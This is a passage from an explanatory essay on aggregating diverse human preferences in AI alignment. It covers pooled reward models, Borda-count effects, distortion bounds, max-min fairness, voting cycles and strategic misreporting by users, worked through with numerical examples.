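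This doesn't contradict Proposition 5.1, because symmetry rules out the populations in the proofs. In the 50–50 mixture, a quarter of the users like a far more than average and nobody dislikes it as strongly. However, symmetry doesn't limit how much data the estimator needs. Suppose half the users prefer a by 6 points and half prefer b by 4. Option a has the higher average and wins about 50.8% of the time, so its lead would take about 17,000 comparisons to reach two standard errors. If the preferences were 11 and 9 points, it would take about 350 million.

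Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover the average in general. They illustrate the failure of standard training with a population in which 70% of users prefer an option by 1 point and 30% strongly oppose it. If the minority opposes it by 10 points, the average gap is −2.3 points, yet the option wins 51% of comparisons. The sign estimator would also choose it, because it follows the majority on each pair. A designer worried about intense minorities therefore can't rely on the symmetry assumption, and anonymous choices between two options can't show whether it holds.

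The researchers call their conditions "natural" in a lay summary of *The Sign Estimator* for ICML 2026, and economists often assume symmetric, bell-shaped differences in taste. The method can still help when this assumption isn't exactly true. Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. Standard training disagreed with the population's average preference on 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. Even a perfect estimate of the average preference wouldn't show whether the users were allied or opposed.

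### Comparing two known groups

If the system knows which group each user belongs to, it can test whether two groups choose differently. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, do this without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose each group makes k comparisons of every pair of options, and for one pair, option a wins X times in the first group and Y times in the second. That pair contributes

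(X² − X + Y² − Y) / (2(k − 1)) − XY/k,

and the test statistic T is the sum over all pairs. On average, each pair adds k/2 times the squared difference between the groups' true chances of picking a, so T averages zero if the groups are alike. Subtracting X and Y removes the amount that chance alone would add to the squares. With ten comparisons per group, scores of 8 and 3 contribute 1.04, while scores of 5 and 5 contribute −0.28.

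In the simplest version of the test with d options, the groups count as different if T reaches 11d. This is very cautious for small problems. With two options the threshold is 22, and even groups that always choose opposite options would need 44 comparisons each to reach it. The alternative is a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the comparisons between the groups and counts how often the shuffled data give a T at least as large as the real one. With four comparisons from each group and complete disagreement, that happens in 2 of the 70 possible shuffles, or about 3%.

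The number of comparisons needed for each pair is on the order of 1/(dε²), where d is the number of options and ε is the typical difference between the groups' choice probabilities. More options help because small differences add up across pairs. But Rastogi and colleagues prove that if each group compares each pair only once, no test works reliably without further assumptions about the probabilities.

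The permutation test was applied to two surveys of sushi preferences. In one, 5,000 people ranked ten popular kinds, and in the other, 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds out of a hundred. Here the test shuffled whole rankings instead of single comparisons, because the comparisons within one person's ranking aren't independent. In both surveys, it found significant differences between men and women, between people above and below 30, and between people from eastern and western Japan, whether classified by current home or by where they lived until age 15.

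These differences don't show that the groups have different favourites, because this test, like the gradient test on a preference model's parameters, would separate Ruth and Karim in case A. A negative result doesn't prove that groups agree, either. The test found no significant change in the relative performance of European football teams from one season to the next, but the data included at most two matches per season for each pair of teams.

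### Answers that aren't preferences

Rastogi and colleagues also used their test to compare two ways of questioning people. Some workers, chosen at random, compared items directly, and the others gave numerical ratings, which the researchers converted into comparisons. The tasks included guessing ages from photographs and judging advertising taglines. The two methods produced significantly different results (p = 0.003), so the form of a question can create what looks like a disagreement between groups.

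Some ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked in the PRISM dataset for people who had rated the same or nearly the same chatbot exchange more than once. One person who wrote "Hello" scored the chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which one person had rated both, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of them. They then examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by that much, and judged that 25 reflected no real attitude and 14 reflected opinions formed on the spot.

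They found similar problems in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls. For pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. When people rate this inconsistently, their disagreement with each other gives a designer little reason to train separate models for them.

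Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests, but it isn't clear that the new verdicts were better. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as about 13 points more harmful. Part of that gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering could therefore remove people who sincerely hold more lenient views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward models.

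Consistency checks also miss annotators who understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each applies their meaning consistently, the designer may mistake an ambiguous question for a conflict over what the chatbot should do. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question in such cases and reserving personalised models for real differences in values.

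Forced choices can also make indifferent people appear to disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether split choices come from lasting differences between people, from people having to choose without a clear favourite, or from both. A "no preference" button would help separate these explanations if indifferent people were willing to press it.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept as many chatbot answers as they liked. The 20 participants were Malaysian, and many of the 107 prompts were on contentious local subjects. Three participants judged the three answers to each prompt. The paper gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Some people might say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other,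 even if most people accept both.

For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three participants accepted the same answer, and this was true of two or more answers. Chua and colleagues call the extra answers a hidden consensus. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The 79% figure therefore reflects how readily participants accepted answers, and doesn't show that they agreed on particular ones.

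In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one of the three answers. Two such people could pick different favourites in a forced choice and so be counted as disagreeing, even if each would have accepted the other's choice.

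## What the optimiser does when opposed users are pooled

A designer who can't tell whether users disagree can still fit one model to all their choices and pass it to an optimiser. If the users are opposed, the result can depend on details that nobody would give as a reason for it, such as how often the designer included a particular alternative.

### Scores that count wins

Suppose q(b) is how often b is the alternative in a comparison. Training adjusts the scores r until no small change to any of them would reduce the total penalty. With plenty of data, that happens when, for every option a,

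Σ q(b) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = Σ q(b) × P(a preferred to b),

where both sums run over all the alternatives. The right-hand side is a's Borda count, its average chance of beating an alternative from the comparison set. The left-hand side is the Borda count that the model predicts for a, which rises with a's score. So an option with a higher Borda count must get a higher score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this for reward models. Shirali and colleagues adapted it, as Proposition 4.2, to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

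Borda count can differ from average utility because choices between two options look almost the same whether a preference is strong or very strong.

Pooling by Borda count does no harm to allied users. If every user likes x* at least as much as any other option, then each is at least as likely to choose x* over a given alternative as to choose any other option over it. So x* has the highest Borda count, whichever alternatives the designer samples. When users are opposed, the option with the highest Borda count can depend on which alternatives are sampled.

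### A compromise few people want

Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths:

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Types A and C each pick medium over short 73% of the time, and type B does 5% of the time. Medium therefore wins 50.3% of these comparisons, and by symmetry it beats long equally often. Short and long tie, so medium gets the top score despite having the lowest average utility. Only type C likes medium best, and its preference is slight.

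Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", but someone trying to help the worst-off user would also choose medium, since it is the only length that leaves nobody with 0. But pooled training doesn't reliably protect the worst-off user. If every type valued medium at 0.9 instead of 1, medium would win only 48.8% of its comparisons and rank last, while still being the best length for the worst-off user.

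A simulation produced the same pattern with 40 responses arranged in a circle and three types of user whose favourites were ten steps apart. The policy with the best average reward favoured the responses that the two outer types liked best, while DPO favoured responses near the middle type's favourite. A correction based on pairs of answers from the same person moved DPO's policy towards the outer two favourites.

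### The alternatives that users happened to see

Suppose Ruth values options a, b and c at 6, 1 and 4, and Karim values them at 3, 9 and 4. Option b has the highest average, at 5, followed by a at 4.5 and c at 4. If each user makes the same number of choices, b beats a 50.2% of the time. But a beats c 57.5% of the time, while b beats c only 52.0% of the time, so a looks better the more often c is the alternative.

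In this example, which comes from Shirali and colleagues, a and b appear equally often. The higher score goes to b when c makes up 2% of the alternatives and to a when c makes up 4%, with the switch at about 3.7%. Collecting more data in the same proportions won't correct this. The sign estimator from Aouad and colleagues would choose b in both cases because b wins each direct comparison, but it would still choose the medium summary in the previous example.

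Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a scale from A ("very likely") to D ("not at all likely"). The researchers estimated how Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each answer. D had the highest average value across users. C won the Borda count when all four answers were sampled equally, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the winner.

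This question was chosen as an illustration. Across 1,519 questions, changing the sampling could change the Borda ranking in 306 cases (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). The top answer was stable in the other 91%, which is a fair point in favour of pooling. However, the survey respondents weren't choosing a shared outcome, so these percentages may not carry over to decisions they would have to live with.

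Chatbot leaderboards have the same weakness, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. LM Arena fits one score per chatbot to its visitors' votes, but shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others.

### Blurring two peaks into one

A model that learns from limited data has to assume that neighbouring settings have similar utilities. If it assumes too much similarity, it can merge two users' separate peaks into one.

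In case C on the dial, Ruth's and Karim's utilities are bell curves of width 0.1 centred on 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the learned model replaces each utility with a weighted average of the utilities around it, using a Gaussian of width s as the weights. Ignoring the ends of the dial, each curve then has a width of √(0.1² + s²). By the two-width rule for equal bell curves, the peaks merge when

0.6 ≤ 2√(0.1² + s²), or s ≥ 0.283.

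At that point the blurred model looks like this:

| | Dial at 0.2 | Dial at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum predicted by the blurred model | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| True sum of the users' utilities | 1.00 | 0.022 |

The optimiser chooses 0.5, where Ruth and Karim each get about 0.011. Blurring would do no damage if the system served only one of them, because each person's blurred curve still peaks at that person's ideal. A designer who kept the two curves separate would see that the ideals are far apart and could suggest taking turns.

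Merging these peaks takes a blur nearly three times as wide as the original curves. When the ideals are only 0.3 apart, a blur of about 0.11 is enough, and the midpoint then gives each user about 0.32. More data can help here, unlike with the sampling problem, because a flexible model can learn sharper peaks when it has more comparisons near them.

### When a small group minds a great deal

Pooling can also favour a majority with only a weak preference. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly prefer answer b to answer a, valuing b at 1 and a at 0.5. The other 10% also value a at 0.5 but find b offensive and value it at −10. Answer b wins 56.0% of comparisons, so the fitted model ranks it first, even though its average utility is −0.1 and a's is 0.5.

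Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to measure how pooling treats minorities. They simulated 60 raters in three groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. One pooled reward model was compared with three separate ones, which the researchers trained after sorting the data into clusters:

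| Group | Pooled model's accuracy | Separate models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Everyone | 46.9% | 67.9% |

Separate models reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The pooled model did no better than chance overall, which suggests that a simple model may learn little when incompatible tastes are pooled. It was a logistic regression, and a more flexible model might have done better. Each group had 20 raters, so being outnumbered can't explain the differences, and the experiment doesn't show that a larger group's preferences override a smaller group's. About 15 raters supplied the test data, and the experiment didn't include training a language model on the rewards.

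A designer who has a record of each user's preferences can protect a minority while still optimising a single objective. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. The method assumes that each user's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an outcome. In the example of the offensive answer, maximising the true average would be enough to pick option *a*. A limit on harm matters when the majority is so large that maximising even the true average would sacrifice the minority.

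### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the worst case by *distortion*, the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces. The best possible distortion is 1, and a distortion of 5 means users get a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number k sets how reliably users pick what they prefer. Somebody who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73% of the time when k = 1 and 99.995% of the time when k = 10. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

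D(k) = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many options. This is 1.08 for k = 1 and about 5 for k = 10.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison splits 50–50. With k = 10, suppose 4.8% of users value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority's strong preference for a cancels out the majority's weak preference against it. Option a has an average utility of 0.048 and each of the others has about 0.0095, but no method can identify a from the comparisons.

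Standard training can do worse than this minimum. If there is no limit on how far it can move the language model, the distortion is at most D(k)², or about 25 for k = 10, and for large k the worst-case distortion is at least about k. If the language model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with k.

In a version of the proof with k = 10, 999 of every 1,000 users value a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. The remaining user values b at 1 and the others at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of that one user. Suppose a and b each meet c 2,000 times as often as they meet each other. The fitted model then ranks b above a, although a wins 73% of their direct comparisons. This matters little if the optimiser can choose c, but if the original language model almost never writes c and the optimised model has to stay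 close to it, the choice is effectively between a and b. The optimiser then picks b, which has an average utility of 0.001, over a, which has about 0.1.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this mistake. It treats training as a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing answers that users prefer to the other's, and settles on a policy that no permitted rival beats on average. Here it would choose a. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds D(k), the best possible guarantee. The policy with the highest average utility is one of the permitted rivals, so the Nash policy must win at least half of its comparisons with that policy, which limits how much lower its average utility can be.

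Defenders of standard training reply that the exponential loss requires unusual conditions. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the loss to a mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and those the original language model tends to write. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. When the two sets of answers match and training caps extreme rewards, the distortion grows only in proportion to k, as it does for the best possible method. A lay summary of the paper concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make standard training break down.

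This is a good reply to the exponential bound, and it gives developers a reason to collect comparisons on their own model's answers. It helps less when a developer reuses a public dataset of another model's answers. It also concerns average utility, which can be high while a particular group does badly. Nash learning has the same limitation, and would choose the offensive answer because that answer wins 56% of comparisons.

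Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained several policies, and calculated how well each policy served six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age and expertise. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under pooled Nash learning and 1.12 under an untrained policy that chose coffees at random. Pooled training raised average welfare overall but lowered it for several groups.

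A policy that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08, but that isn't possible if everyone has to drink from the same pot. Random choice isn't a generally sensible alternative either. A second test used AI-generated ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue, including two wrong ones. The worst group's distortion was higher under random choice (1.74) than under pooled Nash learning (1.36).

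### What stronger optimisation adds

In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe two stages of loss. Fitting one reward model first compresses people's judgements into a "majoritarian compromise". Optimisation then concentrates the language model's behaviour around that compromise.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate how much optimisation amplifies a majority preference. Suppose two answers are equally likely before training and a share p of raters prefers the first. If β is the strength of optimisation, the odds that the trained model gives the first answer are (p/(1 − p))^β. Developers typically use strengths between 10 and 100.

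| Raters who prefer the first answer | Its probability at β = 1 | At β = 10 | At β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

A weak optimiser keeps some variety in its answers, while a strong one can give the same answer every time even when users are almost evenly split. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without a penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer. A stronger penalty preserves variety but makes the model fit people's preferences less well, according to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025).

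Strong optimisation also magnifies the pooled model's mistakes. In the summaries example, the fitted score for medium length is only about 0.013 higher than the others. If all three lengths start out equally likely, medium's probability is 36% at β = 10 and 64% at β = 100, and it approaches 100% as β increases further. The score that the optimiser maximises rises throughout, while users' average utility falls from 1.22 before training to 1.12 at β = 100, and eventually to 1.

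The blurred dial is a more extreme case. Setting it at random each day would give Ruth and Karim about 0.24 each on average, more than 20 times what they get when the optimiser finds the blurred model's exact peak.

The best defence of strong optimisation is that much disagreement is noise. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the public dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If they are right, favouring the majority cancels out mistakes, as a vote does. Slocum and colleagues' method has separate settings for variety and for closeness to the original model, so it can reproduce the raters' split exactly. In their experiments it worked best somewhere between an exact split and standard training, because quality fell when they pushed variety too far. Opposed users also don't always need variety,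 since Ruth and Karim do better with a steady midpoint in case B.

Users might hope to get round a one-sided model by telling it what they want. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether this still works after heavy training. They used everyday dilemmas with two possible answers that expressed opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of three language models towards one side, then asked new questions with and without an instruction to answer from a particular side.

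Without instructions, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. With more training, or a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, they also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. In most of these failures, the models also could not recognise which answer expressed the requested view, and few of the failures were refusals. Extra training in recognising the two sides restored much of the lost ability without greatly changing the models' default answers.

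The main experiments trained on unanimous preferences for one side, so they don't show what happens when a developer pools real users who disagree. They do suggest that if pooling gives one side a small lead and strong optimisation makes the model favour that side consistently, outvoted users may find it harder to get a different answer even when they ask for one. A developer who checks only the quality of individual answers could miss the change. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each answer can still score well after a model has lost its variety, so the developer has to compare many answers to detect the loss.

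## What is lost when allied users are kept apart

If users want the same outcome, giving each of them a separate model leaves each model with less data to learn from, and the system may make them compete when they have no conflict to resolve. A designer who has seen pooling harm opposed users might separate everyone as a precaution.

### Fewer comparisons for each model

Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If a designer divides N comparisons equally among k groups, each group's model learns from N/k of them, so its error is about √k times that of one pooled model. Four groups double the error, and 25 groups multiply it by five. To recover the pooled model's accuracy, the designer would need k times as many comparisons.

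How much users lose by being modelled separately depends on the rule the system uses to settle differences between the models. Suppose ten groups all prefer the dial at 0.5, each group's loss is the squared distance from that setting, and the system has estimated each group's ideal with a standard error of 0.1. Averaging the ten estimates gives an expected loss of 0.001. Max-min sets the dial halfway between the highest and lowest estimates, which gives an expected loss of about 0.0019. If the groups take turns using their own estimated ideals, the expected loss is 0.01, ten times as much as with averaging.

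Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, try to keep the groups' reward models separate without giving up so much data. Group g's score for an answer x is

r_g(x) = w_g1 t₁(x) + … + w_gK t_K(x),

where t₁ to t_K are traits of the answer that the system learns from everybody's comparisons, and the weights, which add up to 1, show how much the group cares about each trait. The method then trains one language model by the max-min rule, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with fully separate reward models.

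According to one analysis, the error in every group's model shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, not just the group's own share. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, that would be a tenfold improvement. The claim is too strong, because other people's choices can help to identify the traits but only a group's own choices reveal how it weights them. If a group has made only one comparison, more data from everyone else won't reveal what it wants.

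Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated groups. In one task, GPT-2 continued film reviews. The majority wanted short texts, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to a positive tone and 30% to brevity. In another, a small model solved school maths problems. Both groups gave 20% of the weight to a correct answer, and the rest went to brevity for the majority and to elaborate step-by-step reasoning for the minority. This table gives the minority's average score:

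| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared traits | Maths: separate models | Maths: shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

When the system knew the groups' preferences exactly, max-min reached 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the maths. On the reviews, sharing traits closed between a third and nearly half of the gap to 0.808. On the maths, it helped small minorities, but separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. One would expect such a switch from the break-even calculation for pooling. But the separate models did worse with 5% of the data than with 1%, which suggests that luck in training had a large effect.

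In a third task, the minority wanted helpful answers and the majority cared mostly about harmless ones. With a 1% minority, sharing traits raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority already had the lower score, so sharing traits made the result worse by the max-min standard. None of these experiments included an ordinary pooled model, so they don't show whether keeping the groups apart was worthwhile.

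### When one group decides for everybody

Max-min trains on whichever group's model gives the lowest score, even if that model is badly wrong. In the film review task with a 1% minority, the majority scored only 0.445 under separate models, compared with 0.848 when the system knew everyone's preferences. Training probably followed the minority's poorly estimated model much of the time. A shortage of data about the majority's tastes can't explain the low score, because the majority supplied 99% of the data.

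Suppose 100 users all like the dial best at 0.3. The system puts 99 of them in one group and estimates their ideal correctly, but it misestimates the remaining user's ideal as 0.9 from a few noisy choices. Max-min sets the dial at 0.6, where all 100 users lose 0.09, including the one the rule was meant to protect. Averaging over users would set it at 0.306, where each loses 0.000036.

A group can also take control by being hard to please. Suppose plan a is worth 10 to each of 99 users and 1 to the last user, while plan b is worth 4 to each of the 99 and 1.1 to the last. Even with better data, max-min would pick b, so each of the 99 would lose 6 for the last user to gain 0.1.

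Mukherjee and colleagues state that the worst-off group, which controls the outcome under max-min, is the one whose own ideal language model would give the most varied answers. People with mild preferences are often in this group because they would change the original model very little, so max-min could let those who care least decide. But the statement can't be true of raw reward scores, because their arbitrary zero points affect which group comes last but not any group's ideal language model.

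Defenders of max-min can reply that the worst-off group is supposed to have priority, but only until another group falls below it. An average has the opposite fault, since it would let one user lose 500 so that 99 others could gain 6 each. This reply is a good answer to the example of the two plans, at least if the scores are comparable, but it doesn't help with the dial set at 0.6, where nobody gains anything.

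Blending each group's estimate with the population average, as Raj does for individual raters, would help with badly measured groups. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each group's score can make things worse if the margin is larger for groups with less data, because the group with the least data will look worst off more often and gain even more control. SharedRep-RLHF avoids this problem by subtracting the same margin from every group.

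### Several people rewarding one agent

Users can also waste effort by trying to steer a shared system separately. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies several "principals" who each offer payments to one agent. The principals can't see what the agent does, so they tie the payments to results. The agent considers only the total offered. Examples include a firm taxed by several levels of government and a brand manager who answers to a marketing director and a finance director.

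The principals' combined payments are the cheapest that would produce the action the agent takes. Any principal can design her offer to cancel out the others' and set a new total, so if a cheaper total would produce the same action, one of them would switch to it. The agent also takes the action that the principals would have chosen together if he doesn't mind risk, doesn't care which action he takes, or most prefers the action that is best for them jointly. Otherwise, separate offers generally lead to a worse action than cooperation would.

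This can happen even when the principals want exactly the same thing. Suppose four tenants share a caretaker, and each unit of his effort is worth £2.50 to each tenant. Supplying e units costs him the equivalent of £e²/2. The results depend partly on luck, so a total bonus of £b per unit exposes him to risk that is as bad for him as losing £b²/2. He supplies b units of effort, and a flat fee covers any of his costs that the bonus doesn't. The tenants' joint gain is then 10b − b² pounds.

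If the tenants act together, they offer a bonus of £5 and gain £25. If they act separately, each offers 50p, the total bonus is £2, and their joint gain is only £16. A tenant who raises her bonus has to compensate the caretaker for all the extra risk, but she receives only a quarter of the benefit. If he didn't mind risk, the total bonus would be £10 whether they cooperated or not.

One remedy is for the tenants to make their offers to a risk-neutral intermediary, who then makes a single offer to the caretaker. Bernheim and Whinston show that this restores the cooperative result, provided the tenants can't also deal with the caretaker directly.

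Outcomes are better when everyone has complete information. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) let bidders offer a payment for each possible action, and find that a plausible class of equilibria always produces an efficient action. But an efficient action can still leave the bidders with little. In *Common Agency and Coordination*, lobbies competing to influence a government face a prisoners' dilemma in which the government captures all the available gain.

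The comparison with AI is loose, because nobody has to pay a language model to work harder. It fits better when users have to supply the feedback. Rating answers takes time, and if one model serves everybody, most of the benefit from a careful rating goes to other people.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Instead of letting users bid, a system can let their separate models vote on two options at a time. Suppose Lena now shares the decision with Ruth and Karim:

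| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | a | b | c |
| Karim | b | c | a |
| Lena | c | a | b |

Option a beats b by two votes to one, b beats c, and c beats a, so every option loses to another. If the system holds one vote and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the remaining option always wins, so the order of voting decides the result. For example, starting with a against b leads to c.

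*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no vote is tied, a single reward function can match every majority preference if and only if there is no such circle. A circle rules this out because a function that scores a above b and b above c must also score a above c. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting a reward model. The resulting model ranks options by how many majority contests they win, so the three options in the example tie with one win each.

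If users who really are allied each have a single favourite, they share it, and it wins every vote. Errors in their separate models can still create a circle. If three models had so little data that each ranked three options at random, they would form a circle one time in 18 on average.

In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of possible mixtures of the six rankings of three answers produced a circle. They also prove that as the number of answers grows, a circle somewhere becomes almost certain, and an answer that beats all the others becomes very unlikely. The proof assumes that people draw their rankings independently at random and that no answer is more than a fixed number of times as popular as another. These assumptions exclude allied users, as well as questions with a few good answers and thousands of bad ones. A circle among the bad answers does no harm if some other answer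 beats them all.

When preferences form a circle, Nash learning randomises. For Ruth, Karim and Lena, it gives each option a third of the time, because no other policy beats that mixture on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends the same kind of solution under an older name, maximal lotteries. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces these lotteries back to 1965 and explains that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can calculate them efficiently.

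Liu and colleagues see this randomness as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it protects them only when there is no overall winner. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every other, the Nash solution gives that answer every time. The probabilities are also not proportional to support. Suppose 20% of people share Ruth's ranking, 40% share Karim's and 40% share Lena's. The Nash solution picks a 20% of the time, b 60% and c 20%, even though equal numbers of people favour b and c.

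Whichever option the system draws, a majority would have preferred another. That is tolerable for a chatbot that can draw again for the next user, but less so for a committee that must choose one conference city.

### Side effects of personal outcomes

When users don't have to share an outcome, giving each of them a personal model avoids voting and compromise. Gârbacea reports that personalised models achieve gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. She also warns that a chatbot which learns a user's outlook might keep confirming it. A recommendation system chooses what people read, but a chatbot can also summarise and interpret it for them, which could leave people with fewer shared facts to argue from. A chatbot might also suit someone's present tastes so well that the person never has a reason to revise them.

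Gârbacea supports these warnings by argument. She cites work by Feng and colleagues that measures how far users can escape filter bubbles under different designs, but gives none of its figures. The figure she does give concerns the opposite danger. Abdulhai and colleagues found that after people had used language models extensively, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions. Gârbacea takes this as a sign that pooled training suppresses differences of opinion. But developers may also train chatbots to avoid taking sides, so the figure doesn't show that pooling users' preferences was the cause.

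Besides common safety rules, her remedy is to keep facts the same for everyone and make sure users still meet views unlike their own. She argues that many users would welcome this because they don't want to be trapped in a filter bubble.

Personalised answers might also hide an interest that users share. Suppose Ruth and Karim each complain to their own chatbot, she about heating bills and he about draughts. Ruth's chatbot suggests a cheaper tariff and Karim's suggests a thicker jumper, so neither learns that the other would help to pay for insulation. This point also rests on argument rather than measurement. A system that compared the two users' models could spot the common interest, but the strict limits on data collection that Gârbacea recommends for privacy would make this harder.

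## Exaggeration, collusion and social pressure in users' reports

Comparing users' models can show whether the users agree, but only if their choices reflect what they want. A user who knows that her answers will affect a shared outcome may have a reason to distort them. This distortion can mislead both a system that pools preferences and one that tests for conflict first.

### How exaggeration pays

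Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 1. Ruth's ideal setting is 0.2 and Karim's is 0.6, and each loses the square of the distance from their ideal. The system asks for their ideals and uses the average, so honest reports put the dial at 0.4. If Karim reports 1 while Ruth stays honest, the average is 0.6, his ideal. Ruth's best reply is to report 0, which brings the dial to 0.5. Neither can then do better by changing their report, because they have reached opposite ends of the dial.

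Compared with honest reporting, Karim's loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and Ruth's rises from 0.04 to 0.09. Ruth does worse because her ideal is closer to the end of the dial, which leaves her less room to exaggerate. The conflict also looks worse than it is. The reported ideals are 1 apart instead of 0.4, and the test that adds up the users' losses at the pooled optimum gives 0.5 instead of 0.08.

Users with the same preference can appear to have opposite ones. Suppose Ruth and Karim both want the dial at 0.5. Honest reports give them 0.5. But if Ruth expects Karim to report 1, her best reply is 0, and if he expects her to report 0, his best reply is 1. These reports also set the dial to 0.5, so neither has any reason to change, and the system records them as having opposite tastes.

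Setting the dial to the median report removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose Lena, whose ideal is 0.5, joins Ruth and Karim. The dial goes to 0.5. Ruth would like it lower, but reporting 0 leaves Lena's report in the middle. Ruth can move the median only by reporting more than 0.5, which would make her worse off. Similarly, Karim would like the dial higher, but changing his report can only lower it.

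The median works like this whenever preferences are single-peaked, as they are here. It also resists collusion, because a group can raise the median only if at least one member whose ideal is at or below it reports something above it, which would leave that member worse off. A pair like the one that coordinated its character designs in Szumlanski and colleagues' experiment would gain nothing by colluding on such a dial.

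Two users get the same protection if the designer adds a fixed report of 0.5. With ideals of 0.2 and 0.6, the median is then 0.5, the same setting that exaggeration produced. But now the reports are honest, so the designer can see how far apart the users are.

The drawback is that the median doesn't account for how far the other ideals are from it. If three users' ideals are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the median is 0.2, with a total loss of 0.36. The average of honest reports would be 0.4, with a total loss of 0.24.

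### Gibbard's theorem and the manipulable learner

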